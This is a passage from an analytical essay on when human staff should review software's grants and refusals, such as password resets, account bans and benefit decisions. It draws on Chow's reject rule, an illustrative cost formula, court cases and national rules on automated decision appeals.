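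Some of their distrust of automated refusals is out of date. They describe language models as next-word predictors that can't apply law to facts, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on legal questions. Their worry that software could give a plausible reason unrelated to how it decided is still valid, though a hurried clerk can do the same.

An older argument for taking more care with refusals comes from criminal law. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. An acquittal gives the accused what they asked for, so criminal courts prefer false grants to false refusals.

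A ban resembles a conviction, especially if the platform accuses the user of child exploitation. A dispute over who owns an account is closer to a civil case, because two people claim the same thing and leniency towards one harms the other. Civil courts generally decide for whichever side is more likely to be right. Blackstone's principle is also about which way a court should lean when it is unsure. It doesn't determine which verdicts need a human judge, and a judge or jury hears the evidence before an acquittal as well as before a conviction.

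Having people make all refusals doesn't guarantee careful review. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that, based on internal figures, officers seem to spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She thinks that once software flags a file as high-risk, officers look for reasons to refuse it.

### Review the grants that nobody can take back

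If a stranger resets Ruth's password, she may not find out until he has read her messages. A person who checks the reset beforehand can object on her behalf. This is a strong argument for having a person review irreversible grants, including approvals that could lead to an unnecessary operation or a large payment to a fraudster.

This view seems to have fewer academic advocates, but some software engineers follow a similar approach. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes AI workflows that can stop for human approval before a change takes effect. An organisation can waive approval for low-risk changes, for example when the AI has edited only documentation files on an approved list and the edits pass every automatic check. It can also reuse an earlier human decision from a similar case. If it defines "similar" too broadly, though, a person's approval of one change could let through another that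 they would have rejected.

Most password resets are legitimate, so checking all of them would delay many account owners to stop a few thieves. Irreversibility alone is also a poor reason for a person to review a decision, since a mistaken $5 payment may be impossible to recover but isn't worth ten minutes of an employee's time.

### Review the severe cases, whichever way they go

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) object to rules that require the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI. They argue that a program that checks forms for blank answers needs little supervision, while one that decides claims by itself needs much more. They put systems that grant benefits on their own in the same class as systems that deny them.

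Their model is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case. The Court weighed the individual's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. It allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without a full hearing first, partly because he could have one later and recover the missing payments. The family lost their home and furniture in the meantime, as Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent, and back pay would not have returned the house.

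Martin and colleagues also warn that safeguards can harm the people they are meant to protect. If many claimants opted out of even simple automated checks, an agency would have to run a second, manual system, and everyone might wait longer. Manual decisions aren't reliable either. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, were wrong or lacked proper notice.

This approach can protect both Ruth and a patient awaiting surgery, but somebody has to estimate the severity in advance. Canada assigns an impact level to a whole system, so the level can't identify the applicant whose mother is dying.

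### Always give a human appeal

One approach is that software may grant or refuse, but a person must hear anyone who objects. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions, in addition to checks on the system as a whole.

Finland designed its rules for public authorities in this way. Under the government's bill, as Hirvonen (2022) summarises it, an authority could fully automate a matter that involved no discretion, or for which it had decided in advance how to use its discretion. It had to tell the person about the automation and offer a free appeal, and it couldn't automate its decision on that appeal. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes a Finnish agency's review of automated negative decisions. That procedure might not cover someone harmed by a decision in another person's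 favour.

An appeal brings in information that staff may not have. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) gives the example of software that matches people's records across government databases. Those people can spot a mistake more easily than staff because they know when a record isn't theirs. The paper also calls for people to be involved in individual AI decisions before anyone appeals, with staff and money allocated according to risk.

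Australia's experience shows how much a review depends on the reviewer's authority. After Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients, a Royal Commission called for "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*. In November 2025 the government nevertheless made an automated tool compulsory for setting older people's level of care. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened got a lower level of support, and the human assessors couldn't override the tool. The government has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026.

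### Chow's rule: hand over the doubtful cases

Since the 1950s, engineers have studied when a machine should pass a case to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyses how declining to answer reduces errors. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers only if its most likely answer is probable enough. If handing over a case is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the machine should answer only when that probability is at least 90%.

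The rule needs adjusting when one mistake is worse than the other. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their example treats missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having an expert check the prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the expert is always right, the software should refer a prediction of safe water to the expert when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of dangerously warm water only when that chance is above about 33%.

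The person therefore reviews every day when the chance of dangerous water is between 1% and 67%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the most useful range to review may not be centred on 50%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that no such range exists if review is expensive enough. In that case, the software should decide everything.

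Chow's rule applies the same test to grants and refusals in account recovery. Suppose giving Ruth's account to a stranger costs $1,100, turning Ruth away costs $50 because she can try again tomorrow, and a review by someone who never makes mistakes costs $4. Software should grant the request if the chance that the requester is an impostor is below about 0.4%, and refuse it if the chance that the requester is Ruth is below 8%. A person should decide the rest. If Ruth can't try again and would lose $2,000, software should refuse only if the chance that the requester is Ruth is below 0.2%.

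All of this assumes that the software estimates the chances well. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when those estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. A site could set one threshold for grants and another for refusals, and adjust each using the mistakes it finds.

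### When review pays

Chow's basic rule doesn't allow for careless reviewers or for mistakes that somebody corrects later. A fuller rule can include both.

Suppose software has reached a decision that hasn't taken effect. The decision is wrong with probability p, and a wrong decision causes a loss L. With probability d, someone who can correct the mistake later learns of it, and the correction recovers a share r of the loss. Without review, the expected loss is p·L·(1 − d·r).

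A reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability h, so review saves p·h·L·(1 − d·r) on average. It costs c in staff time. The reviewer may also spoil a right decision, with probability w and at a cost of M, but only in the share of cases, 1 − p, that the software got right. Review therefore pays when:

**p·h·L·(1 − d·r) > c + (1 − p)·w·M**

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simpler condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile if the software's chance of error is greater than the chance of an error remaining after review, plus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. The condition doesn't include mistakes that someone corrects later, which matter a great deal for accounts.

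The figures in this table are invented.

| | Every password reset | Resets to an unknown address | Bans with no further appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the decision is wrong | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| h, chance the reviewer catches it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| L, loss from a wrong decision | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| d, chance the mistake surfaces later | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| r, share of the loss then recoverable | 0.5 | 0.5 | No effect |
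| c, cost of the review | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| w, chance of spoiling a right decision | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| M, cost of spoiling it | $50 | $50 | $500 |
| **Review saves** | **$1.32** | **$132** | **$280** |
| **Review costs** | **about $5** | **about $5** | **about $24** |

Reviewing every reset would cost more than it saved. It would also raise the number of mistakes from 2 to about 21 per 1,000 resets, because reviewers would stop one thief but wrongly turn away about 20 owners, though each owner's delay costs $50 and each theft costs $2,000. With these figures, reviewing a group of resets saves money only if more than about one in 130 is false.

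Resets to an address that isn't on the account easily pass that test. Both groups are grants and the loss is the same, so the difference comes entirely from p. A site that can recognise its risky grants gets most of the benefit of review for a small part of the cost.

Much depends on h. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated staff review of AI-flagged payments and assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors. At 60%, fewer jurisdictions met the simulation's target, although reviews that failed to correct an error still took up staff time. A careless review can also replace a better one if flagged cases get no later check. Australia's care assessors couldn't override the tool, so h was effectively zero however carefully they worked.

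A high M can reverse the result. Suppose a platform suspects users of child exploitation and puts the harm from restoring a real offender at $50,000. Reviewers who wrongly restored 5% of offenders would cause about $2,000 of expected harm per case, far more than the $280 they saved. Leaving these bans to software would still be a bad solution, because the loss to an innocent person is also larger. The platform could use more experienced reviewers or require two people to agree before restoring an account. If they wrongly restored only 0.1% of offenders, the expected harm would fall to $40 per case.

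### Closing the appeal makes the mistake irreversible

Ruth knows her ban is wrong, but this raises d only if someone who can lift the ban listens to her. When the platform rejects her last appeal, d falls to zero, and the share of her loss that a reversal could have recovered no longer matters. Lifting a ban is technically easy, but the platform has made this one irreversible by refusing to review it again.

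Suppose 5% of the software's bans are mistakes. If a good appeal process finds 80% of these mistakes and recovers 90% of the loss from each, having a person review every ban in advance saves about $20 per case and costs about $28, so the platform can reasonably leave the first decision to software. If the platform removes the appeal process, the same review saves $70 per case and is worth doing.

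A platform that automates bans has more reason to have people decide appeals. If it automates appeals too, it has more reason to have people check the bans. It often makes sense for a person to decide the final appeal, because many of the decisions that reach that stage may be wrong, as many appealed Medicare Advantage denials were.

Similar changes can make a grant easier to reverse. A warning to Ruth's old address raises d, and a waiting period before a stranger can read her messages raises r. If these changes raised r from 0.5 to 0.95 for resets to an unknown address, review would still save about $35, down from $132, and a missed mistake would do much less damage.

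### Attackers change the odds

The formula treats p as fixed, but p can rise when thieves find a weakness and use it repeatedly. Suppose a site handles 100,000 resets a week, 200 of them false. If thieves discover a bug and get another 1,000 requests through, p rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%. Reviewing every reset would then be worthwhile until the site found the bug, but an analyst relying on last month's figures would still advise against it.

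Low error rates are also hard to measure. Lonkar calculates that a system would have to handle about 2,995 independent cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Even that result would apply only to the period before a new attack.

Yu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they applied their river software to ten other monitoring stations. A risk estimate based on one river can be too low for another, so they added a safeguard that treats unfamiliar conditions as risky. It flagged every case at the new stations. Sending every case to a person gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

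If a site reviews resets to unknown addresses, thieves will instead try to break into owners' old mailboxes, which the site recognizes. This will move some thieves from the reviewed group to the unreviewed one. Some may also flood the reviewers with requests to make them hurry, which lowers h.

One defence is to review a random sample of the grants that look safe. Martin and colleagues recommend doing this regularly for automated benefits systems. A weekly sample of 500 resets would include about one false grant in normal times and about six after the new attack. At $4 per review, the sample would cost $2,000 a week, compared with $400,000 for reviewing everything. The site could also limit how many risky resets software may grant in a day, which would contain the damage while someone investigated. But thieves could use up the limit and leave real owners waiting.

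Refusals have the same weakness, because people can deliberately get a user banned. A platform that normally bans the right people may suddenly start banning victims, so it needs a person to review a random sample of its bans as well.

### Whose losses count?

The formula adds up losses that fall on different people. If the site reviewed 10,000 ordinary resets, it would spend $40,000 and delay about 200 real owners, at a cost of $50 each. It would stop 12 thieves and save their victims about $13,200 in total. By the formula, review is therefore not worthwhile, but someone who gives greater weight to large individual losses could reasonably disagree, because Ruth loses far more when a stranger takes her account than any delayed owner does.

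A defender of the sum could reply that nobody knows in advance who will be the victim. Each user faces a 0.2% risk of a false grant whenever software resets their password, and many might accept it to avoid delays and higher costs. This argument is fair when the risk is spread evenly, but weaker for a journalist or someone hiding from an abusive former partner, whose risk is much higher than average. Compensation would also help victims, at least with their financial losses.

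The choice also depends on who weighs the costs and benefits. In the ban example, Ruth and other wrongly banned users get the $280 benefit, while the platform pays the $4 for staff. If the platform would lose only $20 in future profit from each user it wrongly bans, review saves it $2.80, which is less than the $4 it spends, so it will prefer to leave the decision to software. A company can therefore follow the formula correctly and still review too little, unless a law, a court or bad publicity makes it count the users' losses.

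### A hearing whatever it costs

Some people object to using such a formula at all, because they think a person who loses their income or their account is entitled to an explanation and a hearing even if the hearing rarely changes the result. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, points out that a violation during an administrative procedure can harm a person's position in that procedure as well as the final outcome. The formula counts this harm to the person's position only if someone includes it in L.

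Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state* summarises a Bloomberg article by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He says that people facing life-altering decisions deserve to have real humans listen to them. He still favours automation if governments plan it well, and thinks it could make dealing with government more humane.

Staff time is limited even when people have a right to a hearing. As Martin and colleagues warn, a benefits office with a fixed budget can give one claimant an hour only by making others wait. But hearing everyone who asks is much cheaper than reviewing every decision. Instead of spending $4 to check each of 1,000 bans, a platform could spend $40 of staff time on each of 100 appeals. At $24 an hour, that is 100 minutes per appeal instead of ten minutes per ban.

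The right also doesn't protect people who don't ask for a hearing. Ruth can't ask for one before a reset she doesn't know about, and many wrongly banned users never appeal. So a platform could guarantee a human hearing to anyone who contests a serious refusal, regardless of cost, and use the formula to decide which grants and uncontested refusals its remaining staff should check.
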